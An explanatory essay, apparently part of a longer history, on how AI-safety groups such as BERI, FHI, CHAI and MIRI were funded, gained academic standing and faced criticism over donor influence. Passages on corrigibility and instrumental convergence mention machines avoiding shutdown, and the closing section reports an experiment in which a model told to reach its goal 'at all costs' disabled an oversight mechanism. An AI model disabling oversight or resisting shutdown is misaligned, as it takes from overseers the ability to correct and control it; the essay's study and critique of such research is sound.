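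The 2017 grant, $1,126,160 awarded in February 2022 and a later $500,000 for interns' stipends, software and computing bring the total to about $2.99m. That is about 17% of the $17.7m Open Philanthropy gave CHAI directly. Even at CHAI, the centre with the closest links to BERI, the university handled most of Open Philanthropy's money, and BERI provided what was awkward for a university to buy.

Two payments from 2021 are harder to confirm, and neither amount is established without the funder's own record. One is $210,000 for summer stipends at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a group of faculty and students that runs a summer research programme for undergraduates. EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* credits Open Philanthropy with over $1.5m of support for the group by June 2022 but does not list the stipends separately. The other is $400,000 for FHI's administration,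 paid through Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective-altruism projects.

There is better evidence that outside money for both groups went through BERI that year. Grantable lists $1,596,000 to BERI in 2021 from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate, for purposes that included the Stanford group, FHI, CSER and CHAI. FHI's faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising at the time, so an outside charity would have been especially useful to it. The entry doesn't divide the sum among the groups.

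### Speed and oversight

A university that doesn't handle the money loses some control over how a group spends it. Nobody can run an open competition for a job in two days, so a professor who needs an assistant quickly will probably choose someone they already know. The university's purchasing office doesn't compare prices, and its finance office may not know the size of the group's real budget. Some universities do keep a record. Teesside University, for example, lists a BERI collaboration on existential risks from AI among its research projects for 2021.

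BERI's users mostly say that working without it would have been worse. BERI sent the survey to 58 people, and 28 replied. On average, respondents thought 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and another 54% would have taken longer or needed more effort. One person praised its help with processes that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". Only one of the 23 people who answered a question about harm said BERI had slowed any project down.

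But these people get a free service, and BERI deliberately favoured those it had helped recently. If BERI had made no difference to whether the other 30 people's projects happened, the 35% would fall to 17%. That assumption is pessimistic, and even 17% would mean a fair number of projects depended on BERI. The survey can't show whether those projects were worth doing, or whether a slower process would have stopped some bad ones.

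The charity BERI responds to concerns about oversight by linking to its tax returns, bylaws, conflict-of-interest policy and audited accounts on its *Transparency* page. The page lists a review instead of a full audit for 2019, and neither for 2018, when BERI spent $3.8m. BERI names donors only if they agree. Its board has three voting members, and the chairman, Critch, works part-time at CHAI, one of the groups BERI serves.

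BERI also bears risks that would otherwise fall on a university. It announced in *BERI Returns All FTX Funds* (Cooper, 2024) that it had returned all its money from FTX after settlement proceedings. Its 2023 accounts list $389,745 of returned grant funds, with no named recipient. If this was the FTX settlement, BERI had received almost four times the $100,000 on record up to July 2022.

The loss of university oversight hardly matters for a software subscription or a month of copy-editing, but it matters more for an engineer who spends years in a professor's laboratory. BERI has a code of conduct, and staff can complain to its director or anonymously to an outside mediator, but neither the director nor the mediator has authority over the professor.

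## How the groups gained academic standing

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) could give a research group an engineer or a computer, but not academic standing. For that, the groups needed things academics already respect: a university's name, well-known endorsers, books from academic presses, conferences, papers at mainstream AI venues, doctoral students and grants from public bodies. Stuart Russell brought most of these to CHAI. FHI began with little more than Oxford's name and spent about ten years using it to get the rest.

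The table lists the main steps up to 2016. Sandberg doesn't say who sponsored FHI's individual conferences, but the Martin School was funding most of the institute at the time, so it probably paid for them.

| Step | Date | Organiser or author | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Catastrophic Risks*, book and conference | July 2008 | FHI | Probably the Martin School |
| First Winter Intelligence Conference | January 2011 | FHI | Probably the Martin School |
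| Second Winter Intelligence Conference | December 2012 | FHI | Probably the Martin School |
| Philosophy and Theory of AI | September 2013 | FHI | Probably the Martin School |
| *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Nick Bostrom | FHI's general funds |
| Puerto Rico conference and open letter | January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and CSER |
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | 2016 | Six researchers | Probably their employers |

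### Asteroids, pandemics and AI

Bostrom edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and Oxford University Press published it in 2008. Twenty-six experts contributed, according to Oxford Martin School's *Book launch for "Global Catastrophic Risks"* (2008). They covered nuclear war, biological weapons, totalitarianism, social collapse and general artificial intelligence. This range helped the book's reception, because a reader who thought the AI chapter far-fetched might still want to read the one on nuclear war. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university post, wrote two chapters and so appeared alongside established scientists.

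FHI launched the book at a conference in Oxford's business school from 17 to 20 July. The topics ranged from supernovae to the insurance industry (Oxford Martin School, *Conference*, 2008). Sir Crispin Tickell, a retired British diplomat, gave the opening lecture (Future of Humanity Institute, 2008). Yudkowsky spoke second the next morning, on "Rationally Considering the End of the World".

The organisers openly sought academic respectability for the subject. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) said on its conference website that it hoped to "increase academic interest in this neglected area". The day after the conference, FHI and another Oxford programme held a workshop for policymakers and some of the academics, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks report published* (2008).

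FHI held its first conference specifically on AI in January 2011. It circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* there, more than three years before publication, and Demis Hassabis spoke about his new company, DeepMind. FHI's second AI conference, in December 2012, ran alongside an annual conference on artificial general intelligence that met in Oxford that year. Both FHI conferences probably attracted mainly people who already expected machines to match humans one day.

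The September 2013 conference, on the philosophy and theory of AI, reached further into mainstream academia. Russell gave the keynote, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took part. Sandberg gives much of the credit for these meetings to Vincent Müller, a philosopher who had joined FHI through the Martin School's programme on future technology.

Russell's keynote was valuable to FHI because many of its critics had learned AI from his textbook. Three years later he opened a centre on the same subject. FHI may well have invited him because he was already worried, so Oxford did not necessarily persuade him.

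### A bestseller from a university press

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*, which gave the book academic standing, and it also became a New York Times bestseller.

Bostrom had published two of the main arguments of *Superintelligence* in a philosophy journal in 2012. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different goals would still pursue many of the same things, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Together they suggest that a capable machine could be dangerous unless its designers take care to prevent it.

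Sandberg writes that FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community", but he does not claim that it thought of all these ideas first. Philosophers could cite a journal article or a university press book more easily than a blog thread, and could reply in the same journals.

The groups won grants from public bodies only after they had built a reputation. CSER and FHI applied jointly to the European Research Council in 2013, most likely without success. FHI won its €2m grant from the same funder after *Superintelligence* was published. The book must have helped, but the new subject, the precautionary principle, may have helped too, because other academics would have recognised it as decision theory.

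### Three days in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute chose mostly outsiders as scientific organisers for its January 2015 conference. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a committee of eleven, none of whom worked at FHI, CSER or MIRI. Six were professors, including Russell, Bart Selman of Cornell and Francesca Rossi, then president of the main international AI conference. The others were DeepMind's three founders, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

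Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and CSER, which were all closer to the rationalist community, provided funds and organisational support. How much each contributed is unknown, but Tallinn's share may have been larger than it looks because he had also paid CSER's early costs.

The organisers left the most contentious subject until people had spent some time together. The first full day had general talks on law, economics and the future of AI, followed by a session on jobs. On the second morning the participants discussed how and when anyone might build human-level AI, and were told to leave machines' goals and ethics for later. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" began at four that afternoon. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke, and Yudkowsky joined the panel. The organisers had excluded the press and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks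 without permission, so a company researcher could take the question seriously without being quoted in the news.

The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) reports that an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI circulated at the conference, and that one of the institute's staff helped organise the event and write the technical agenda. AI researchers could support that agenda without agreeing that extinction was likely. It also laid the groundwork for the grants competition that Musk's gift funded later that year.

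*Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, a LessWrong post, noted many famous names alongside others familiar from the forum and predicted "another extraordinary year for AI risk concerns going mainstream". The group photograph shows 79 people, including Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, Ilya Sutskever and two of MIRI's leaders.

The Future of Life Institute held a follow-up conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. All three of CSER's founders gave talks or sat on panels there, according to CSER (2017).

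### Papers for sceptics

Endorsements could get the groups a hearing, but Sandberg reports that AI practitioners doubted there was "any real science to AI safety". Partly in response and partly out of interest, FHI's staff began to attend AI conferences regularly and publish there. Sandberg thinks this helped make technical AI safety a credible field.

His references show how one idea gained academic standing. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong wrote an FHI technical report on "utility indifference", a way to make a machine indifferent to being switched off. Suppose a machine's expected score is 10 points if it keeps running and 2 if someone switches it off. Its designers could add 8 points whenever a person uses the switch, so that the machine would gain nothing by resisting. But it would also gain nothing by keeping the switch working, which is one reason the idea needed more work.

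Armstrong then wrote a paper on the wider problem, "Corrigibility", with Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI. They presented it in 2015 at a workshop of the main American AI conference. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published "Safely Interruptible Agents" at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, an established, peer-reviewed venue. The subject had taken six years to get from an in-house report to a mainstream conference.

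"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," published the same year, was a larger step and came from outside the university groups. MIRI (2016) lists its six authors as Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Dario Amodei and John Schulman of OpenAI, Christiano of Berkeley, and Steinhardt of Stanford. Christiano and Steinhardt had also helped found the SPARC summer camp, which ties the paper to the rationalist community.

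"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discussed accidents that result from "poor design of real-world AI systems", such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it to be careful. An engineer could start on such a problem at once, without an opinion about superintelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda. FHI and CSER had spent years making the subject respectable, but researchers at AI companies did much to make it an ordinary topic in machine learning.

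### MIRI puts its work up for review

MIRI had worried about much the same risks for longer than any of these groups, but it was not part of a university and published little in mainstream venues. In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to assess the quality of MIRI's technical work with the help of four technical advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, who had all co-written "Concrete Problems".

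MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to learn what additional employees would contribute and to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped with. Two advisers reviewed each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer-science professors and a graduate student, who remained anonymous. The fifth result was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, by then on Open Philanthropy's staff, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research agenda, and Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers then met for a day to compare views.

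Four of the five items dealt with logical uncertainty. Someone who has not calculated the millionth digit of π might reasonably give each digit from 0 to 9 a 10% chance. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because the definition of π determines the digit, so each possibility must have a probability of 0 or 1. MIRI was looking for rules that would allow probabilities like the 10% in this example.

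Before the reviews began, Soares, MIRI's executive director, sent Open Philanthropy his forecasts of what the outside reviewers would think. He published them afterwards in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

| Paper | Forecast: bad | Forecast: so-so | Forecast: good | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |
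| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Competent but unimpressive |
| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Competent but unimpressive |

He correctly predicted that most reviewers would be unimpressed, but he had given the paper that most impressed its reviewer only a 10% chance of doing so. That paper used HOL, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer, and the reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work.

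Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on an agenda with little potential to reduce the risks. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy compared the five items it had reviewed, taken together, to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The items were only a sample of what MIRI had done with the $1.65m it spent in 2015.

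The advisers had just helped write a competing agenda for AI safety research, so they weren't neutral. The outside professors had no such stake, but most of them were also unimpressed. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, was the most favourable of the advisers.

### An argument over forecasters

MIRI's isolation hurt it even when it had a good answer, as one exchange with a reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" shows. The reviewer asked why the paper did not address the simplest method of combining forecasts, which is to trust each adviser according to past success. This method is related to the one Steinhardt had used for his gambler at the races. Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to make the simple method fail.

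In a simplified version, one toss of a fair coin decides the answers to ten questions, and the forecaster must answer all ten before seeing a result. One adviser correctly gives heads a 50% chance each time, and another always gives it 90%. If the coin lands heads, the second adviser appears to have done better ten times. A standard version of the method multiplies each adviser's weight by the probability that adviser gave to what happened, so this single toss raises the second adviser's weight relative to the first by a factor of (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357. If each new toss decides many more questions than the last, the method will keep shifting weight towards whichever adviser happened to guess the latest toss.

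The reviewer had apparently missed this, but Soares accepted part of the blame. He wrote that MIRI's notation was more unusual than it needed to be because "we aren't natives to this subfield". A colleague who worked on online learning would probably have spotted the problem in a draft.

The same reviewer found gaps in the main proof and thought repairing it would take considerable effort. Soares had said beforehand that he would be surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. MIRI published clarifications and maintained that the result stood.

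### MIRI's reply

Soares agreed with many of the criticisms and didn't find "Inductive Coherence" or "Asymptotic Convergence" very compelling on their own either. The first gave a reasoner probabilities that respect logic, so that if two statements exclude each other, their probabilities add up to no more than 100%. The second let a reasoner learn from patterns, such as each digit turning up about equally often in π. The simple methods for achieving each were incompatible, and trying to combine the two led to MIRI's much stronger fifth result, logical induction.

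He thought the deeper disagreement was about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. He doubted anyone could do it without a principled understanding of how the system reasons, and he was more hopeful than the advisers that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. If he was right on both points, abstract mathematics was worth doing even though deep learning was ahead. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, which MIRI posted that October, repeats this pessimism about existing machine-learning techniques.

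Yudkowsky had written a more radical defence before the reviews. He argued that progress in AI safety mostly means seeing a problem clearly, and that the best solutions would look obvious once found. He saw difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". On this view, reviewers who look for difficult results will miss the most useful ones. Some good ideas may look obvious once found, but so do plenty of worthless ones, and his argument gives a donor no way to tell them apart.

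One outside reviewer called MIRI's researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares partly agreed, because MIRI deliberately chose questions that were poorly suited to established methods and "an awkward fit for academia". In 2023, researchers outside universities gave Krueger less principled reasons for their distance from academia. Some said they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and others said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

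MIRI could publish in ordinary venues when it tried. Soares cites a game theory paper by Jan Leike and two MIRI researchers, which appeared at the same 2016 conference as Armstrong and Orseau's paper. He had offered it for the review, but Open Philanthropy didn't use it. He gave it at least a 40% chance of a good verdict, higher than for any of the papers in the table. Leaving it out may have made MIRI look a little further from mainstream computer science than it was.

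### The grant that followed

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year despite "strong reservations". It had considered $1.5m a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Its reasons for making the grant were mostly unrelated to the papers. MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values early and in detail, had helped to start CFAR and SPARC, and might turn out to be right. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

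The donor believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. If so, Russell and the Oxford group had to overcome, among other obstacles, the impression left by MIRI, which shared their concerns.

Days earlier, Open Philanthropy had announced a five-year grant to Russell's centre worth $1.1m a year, a little over twice MIRI's. The published case for funding Russell relied heavily on his reputation. MIRI had nobody with a comparable reputation, so reviewers had to judge MIRI by its individual papers.

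In 2017 Open Philanthropy received a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction from a machine-learning researcher regarded as outstanding in the field. Largely because of that review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75m over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Most of its advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records another $2,652,500 over two years. MIRI never acquired a university's standing, despite these grants.

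### Students and fellows

Doctoral students give a group academic standing that donors can't supply directly, because a university has to admit the students and examiners from outside the group have to pass their theses. CHAI could recruit doctoral students through Berkeley's computer science department.

FHI had to rely on other Oxford departments for academic standing. Its scholarship programme, which began in 2018 with funding from Open Philanthropy, supported Oxford doctoral students in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, among other subjects. The students contributed to FHI's research while earning doctorates in established disciplines, so they would still have a conventional qualification if they later left FHI's field.

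Fellowships for graduates were less formal. Sandberg says FHI's job advertisements attracted plenty of applicants, but many were too narrowly focused to connect their work with anyone else's. The two-year Research Scholars Programme was meant to train the kind of researcher that the ordinary academic route did not produce. It gave scholars time and an Oxford affiliation but no degree.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which opened on 15 May 2020, started at a more junior academic level. It runs a summer research programme for undergraduates and holds talks and discussions. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, a historian of technology, teach a class on "preventing human extinction". The class gave existential risk a place in Stanford's teaching through faculty who are not AI researchers.

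By June 2022, the initiative had also received $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum. Open Philanthropy's $1.5m or more made up about 89% of the total. Stanford provided its name, professors and students, while donors already interested in the subject paid for most of the activities.

MIRI also tried to attract students. According to Good Ventures, it planned to use its 2019 grant for a summer fellows programme, internships and workshops for computer scientists. These could introduce people to MIRI's research problems, but a student who wanted a doctorate still had to find a university and a supervisor willing to accept the topic.

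### Counting papers and asking researchers

Publication counts are weak evidence of whether other academics respected the work. Early on, FHI published 40 journal papers in about 20 months, or about two a month. CHAI published 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021, or three a month, with a far larger staff. FHI was more productive per person, although much of its early work was about human enhancement.

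Citations are only a little more helpful. Two of the works whose influence Sandberg emphasises most are the estimate that 47% of jobs could be automated and a study of government measures against COVID-19. Both brought FHI attention, but neither was about existential risk from AI. He says the COVID study became one of the ten "most widely referenced" papers in the history of the journal Science. He probably means mentions in the news and online, because the journal's most cited papers have had decades to accumulate academic citations.

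FHI helped make surveys of AI researchers common practice, beginning in 2011. In Katja Grace's 2017 survey, AI experts expected human-level AI within a few decades and assigned some probability to extremely bad outcomes, including extinction. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, they expected human-level AI sooner.

These results show that concern about extinction extended beyond Oxford and Berkeley, but not that the respondents had learned it there or thought well of the groups. A researcher might consider the danger real and still agree with the reviewer who found MIRI's problems unexciting. FHI's own standing did benefit, because surveying experts is normal social science and the 2017 survey appeared in a mainstream AI journal.

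By 2025 the philosophers Harding, of Stanford, and Kirk-Giannini, of Rutgers, were treating the field's existence as settled. They call AI safety an academic discipline and cite Bostrom's and Russell's books among its theoretical works, but allow that some readers may prefer to call it a field, since a discipline might need its own departments. They also argue that research on bias, privacy and misinformation belongs to AI safety as much as research on catastrophes does, and that researchers often treat those subjects as marginal. If universities adopt this wider definition, the groups with rationalist roots will be a small part of the discipline they helped to start.

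### Persuasion or progress

AI improved while the groups were trying to persuade people to take it seriously. Sandberg acknowledges that the surprising advances of the 2010s, and especially the 2020s, did much to vindicate FHI's early interest. A department that dismissed the subject in 2008 may have changed its mind because of a conference, or just because it saw what the systems could do.

The timing suggests that progress was the main cause of the recent demand. Applications to MATS rose twentyfold in the three years to late 2025, or by a factor of about 2.7 each year. FHI was under a hiring freeze for the first part of that period and closed in the middle of it, so interest should have slowed if it had depended mainly on the oldest and best-known group.

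MIRI's experience suggests that progress in AI was not enough to give a group academic standing. Better AI made MIRI's warnings more plausible but did not bring it professors or doctoral students, and it made MIRI's mathematics seem less relevant because the successful systems used deep learning. Universities found it easier to reward work on the systems that companies were building, and CHAI, Steinhardt and Krueger had people who could do it. The earlier conferences and grants probably mattered most because they ensured that some of those people were already in universities when demand for this work arose.

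MATS applications also reflect more than academic respect, because the programme is not part of a university and many applicants probably hope for a job at an AI company. Transformer reports that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, and that donors close to effective altruism pay for much of this kind of training.

There are signs of demand inside universities too. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Transformer that "academia is not hurting for students". Cambridge has hired lecturers for CSER's new master's degree, though that course covers every kind of global risk. Universities still struggle to meet the demand because they can't afford to train the largest models, and some researchers believe they need to join a company to do relevant work. Conference papers also bring less prestige than they did when FHI began to write them, since researchers have usually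 read the important ones online months before the conference.

Many students want to learn mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its answers, and their interest has drawn some established researchers in language processing into the subject. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained the attraction in a 2024 paper, writing that "students need advisors" and "funders need grant recipients."

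## Whether the groups are independent of their donors and friends

Saphra and Wiegreffe were half joking about advisers and grant recipients, but other critics have made the complaint seriously. They often treat three claims as one: donors choose which questions academics study, close friendships weaken criticism, and university names make views that other academics have not tested seem more credible. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a donor can fund work on a question without influencing the answer, and friends can share a mistake even if no donor funds them.

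### A study that began with a list of grants

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examined how the people around AI safety spread their ideas and decide what to believe. Shazeda Ahmed had noticed them at AI events while she was a doctoral student at Berkeley. They seemed tight-knit but marginal until the FTX Future Fund began giving away large sums in 2022. She and four colleagues at Princeton therefore started with the people the fund had paid, as she explains in the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Most people drawn to the subject had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or statistics, and many had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*.

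The researchers call these people an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They describe four practices that sustain it. Web forums and career advice draw in newcomers. Forecasting turns guesses about AI into numbers that people can compare and debate. Research papers, some posted only on forums, build on one another quickly and often without peer review. Prize competitions let a sponsor set a question and reward the answers its judges like.

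According to Ahmed and her colleagues, these practices reinforce one another, and the ideas keep reaching the public because members work in companies, universities and policy organisations. FTX's bankruptcy was an unplanned test of this. Ahmed had asked her co-authors what the study would be worth if the community dissolved within a year, but the community grew.

The study can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. The researchers wanted to give "a rich analytical description" of one community and did not explore comparable ones in depth, so a reader can't tell whether AI ethics or economics is any different. They also started from FTX's grants, and therefore with people who had wanted that donor's money. None of the four practices requires a donor to change anyone's findings.

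The study appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, describe this process in Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), and Metcalf calls it "supportive". He says many of the papers had been hard to publish, partly because earlier reviewers had discouraged their authors from writing about power.

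Somebody posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where they received three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and couldn't see the main point. The person who had shared the paper replied that it wasn't theirs, and the last comment was about formatting. Nobody disputed or defended the findings. That is a poor response from a forum known for long arguments, but one thread is weak evidence about a whole community.

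### Ideas in common

The same issue carried a broader attack by Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's work on ethical AI, and Émile Torres, the philosopher who found Bostrom's old email. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's institute, DAIR, says the paper explains why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Gebru and Torres trace the ideas behind that goal to eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies their argument to AI-safety research and calls its community dynamic but insular.

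Much of the movements' shared history is undisputed. Sandberg himself traces effective altruism back to transhumanism through the rationalists. But a shared origin doesn't show what a particular researcher believes now. Torres told Hendrix that many employees of AI companies reject these ideas or don't know how close they are to them. The same is probably true of many students at CHAI. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan doubts that the label is informative.

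The history helps explain how donors and academics found each other. Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays before he met Price. If a donor and a researcher already share a worry, the donor can get the research they want without asking anyone to change their mind, and it is hard for an outsider to tell who influenced whom.

### Donors and the choice of questions

Nitasha Tiku investigated donor money on American campuses for the Washington Post in *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. She reported that AI-safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, many led by students with fellowships from Open Philanthropy. According to Tiku, the foundation had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a "pipeline of talent", and a student leader could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000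 for the group's expenses.

An Open Philanthropy employee replied in an EA Forum thread, *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, that the half-billion was eight years of spending on AI, broadly defined, and that less than 5% of it had gone to student activities. That is under $25m, or about $3m a year. Only someone organising full-time in an expensive city could get $80,000. One American organiser had supplied a typical group's budget, which came to about $7,500 for food, books, software and a retreat. These corrections make the student clubs look much smaller, but one foundation was still paying for similar activities at many universities at once.

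Money can more directly change what a professor works on. Ahmed told Hendrix that the FTX Future Fund paid for some computer-science professors to do research instead of teaching for a semester, and that the professors saw this as just another grant. Dan Hendrycks, a former CHAI student, thinks donors also affect which research topics become popular. Transformer reports that he called the recent rush into mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers".

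Gebru complains that all this has drawn attention away from harms AI already causes, such as racist decisions about mortgages. "The conversation is just hijacked," she told Tiku. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that those harms deserve a robust response and have the same root as the theoretical ones, because in both cases a system does not behave as its programmers intended. Levine may be right about the engineering, but he doesn't answer her point about attention. Moskovitz's money probably wouldn't have gone to Gebru's field otherwise, but a professor who takes up AI safety has less time for other subjects.

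Levine also said that other funders had neglected these risks because they seemed speculative. That was largely true when FHI began, but is less so now that the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and Canada's national AI programme have funded some of these academics. Ahmed told Overthink that the community had helped create grant pools of about $20m at the US National Science Foundation. Even so, federal agencies' limited interest in alignment may leave an American professor with few other funders to apply to, which makes the donors' choices matter more.

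Other subjects depend on a few funders too. In the same interview, Ahmed says that John McCarthy credited himself with coining the term "artificial intelligence" when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre of computer science, gets 42% of its research funding from the US Department of Defense. Such dependence is common, though not necessarily harmless. It is less common for a single donor to provide as large a share of a university centre's money as Open Philanthropy has provided of CHAI's.

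Some of the academics have publicly disagreed with their donors. The clearest case is Paul Edwards, who had accepted Open Philanthropy's money for Stanford's initiative. When Tiku asked about AI taking over enough computers to end humanity, Edwards said it was "not happening", because there would be too many humans in the loop for another 20 or 30 years. He still thought climate change was a bigger threat than AI, the donor's main worry, though ChatGPT had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety. Stephen Luby, who runs the initiative with him under the same grant, found the arguments about AI more persuasive and had rearranged his lessons to emphasize the risk.

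Price had done much the same ten years earlier, when he said publicly that he did not share Tallinn's pessimism. Soares published objections to Open Philanthropy's review, and MIRI still got a larger grant the next year.

These cases show that established people could disagree. Price had an endowed chair, Edwards had decades of research behind him, and Soares ran his own organisation. A postdoc whose contract depends on the next grant has more reason to be careful. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a news article about AI policy in Washington, quotes a biosecurity researcher who called the donors' network there "an epic infiltration" but would not be named, to avoid "blowback from EA-linked funders". One anonymous source is thin evidence, but if other researchers keep quiet for the same reason, few of them will say so in print.

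Professors who apply for a grant are usually interested in the subject already, so counting grants doesn't show how much donors change what people study. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won with applicants who narrowly lost. Suppose 10% of each group's papers were about AI safety before the competition, and three years later the share is 40% for the winners and 25% for the losers. The losers' share rose by 15 percentage points without the money, so the grants account for only about 15 points of the winners' 30-point rise. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round might be large enough for such a study, but the institute would have to release its rankings.

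### When the letters survive

When Ahmed presented her work at Princeton, Molly Crockett asked whether the community had a culture of disclosure like the one now around research funded by the tobacco industry. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had instead found people on web forums advising one another not to mention a project's link with effective altruism.

A case from nutrition research has much stronger evidence. In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry body, commissioned Harvard scientists to review the research on diet and heart disease. In their review, the scientists blamed fat and cholesterol for heart disease and played down sugar. The New England Journal of Medicine published it in 1967 without mentioning the foundation. Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz later found the foundation's correspondence with the scientists in archives and published their analysis in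 JAMA Internal Medicine in 2016. The foundation had paid $6,500 (nearly $50,000 in 2016 prices), set the review's objective, supplied articles and seen drafts.

Despite those letters, David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer argued in Science in 2018 that the Harvard scientists already held these views about fat, and that industry funding was normal at the time. The foundation may have found researchers who agreed with it rather than buying their agreement. The same doubt applies to any donor who supports people with similar worries.

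Nobody appears to have published comparable letters about FHI, CSER or CHAI. The nearest thing to documented pressure is FHI's attempt to get Open Philanthropy to intervene with Oxford, which concerned the institute's management rather than its findings. The lack of letters is only mildly reassuring, since the sugar correspondence took about fifty years to become public.

Disclosure is easier to check because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish lists of their grants. Anyone could count how many of a funded group's papers acknowledge the money. This would work less well for help that reached a group through BERI, because the original donors are often hard to identify.

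### Friends as judges

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend, could go wrong in the way that research on ape language did. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised an infant chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words into new phrases. Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, so they are not hostile to AI-safety research.

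Many of the ape researchers were attached to their animals, hoped for fame and recorded the most impressive moments. Herb Terrace also began as a believer and hoped his chimpanzee Nim would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. But he documented every session and counted the signs. The videos showed trainers unknowingly prompting Nim, whose most famous "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Terrace asked whether the animals had merely learned to keep signing until a treat arrived, a possibility few others had tried to rule out. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

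Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in experiments on AI: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions and too much language that presumes intentions. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then let it discover that it could disable an oversight mechanism. Suppose a model did this in 30 of 100 trials, but in only 2 of 100 without that instruction. The model would clearly be able to disable the mechanism, but 2 in 100 would be a better estimate of how often it did so unprompted. Without the second set of trials, someone who already feared scheming could easily read too much into the first.

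The analogy has limits. Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming could be real, since AI systems often find unintended ways to earn a reward and learn from text full of human deceit. They want better experiments because they take the danger seriously. Much of this research comes from companies and non-profits, so it is indirect evidence about university centres.

They explain the weak experiments partly by social causes. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they write that most of the papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that expects AGI soon, which creates a risk of groupthink.

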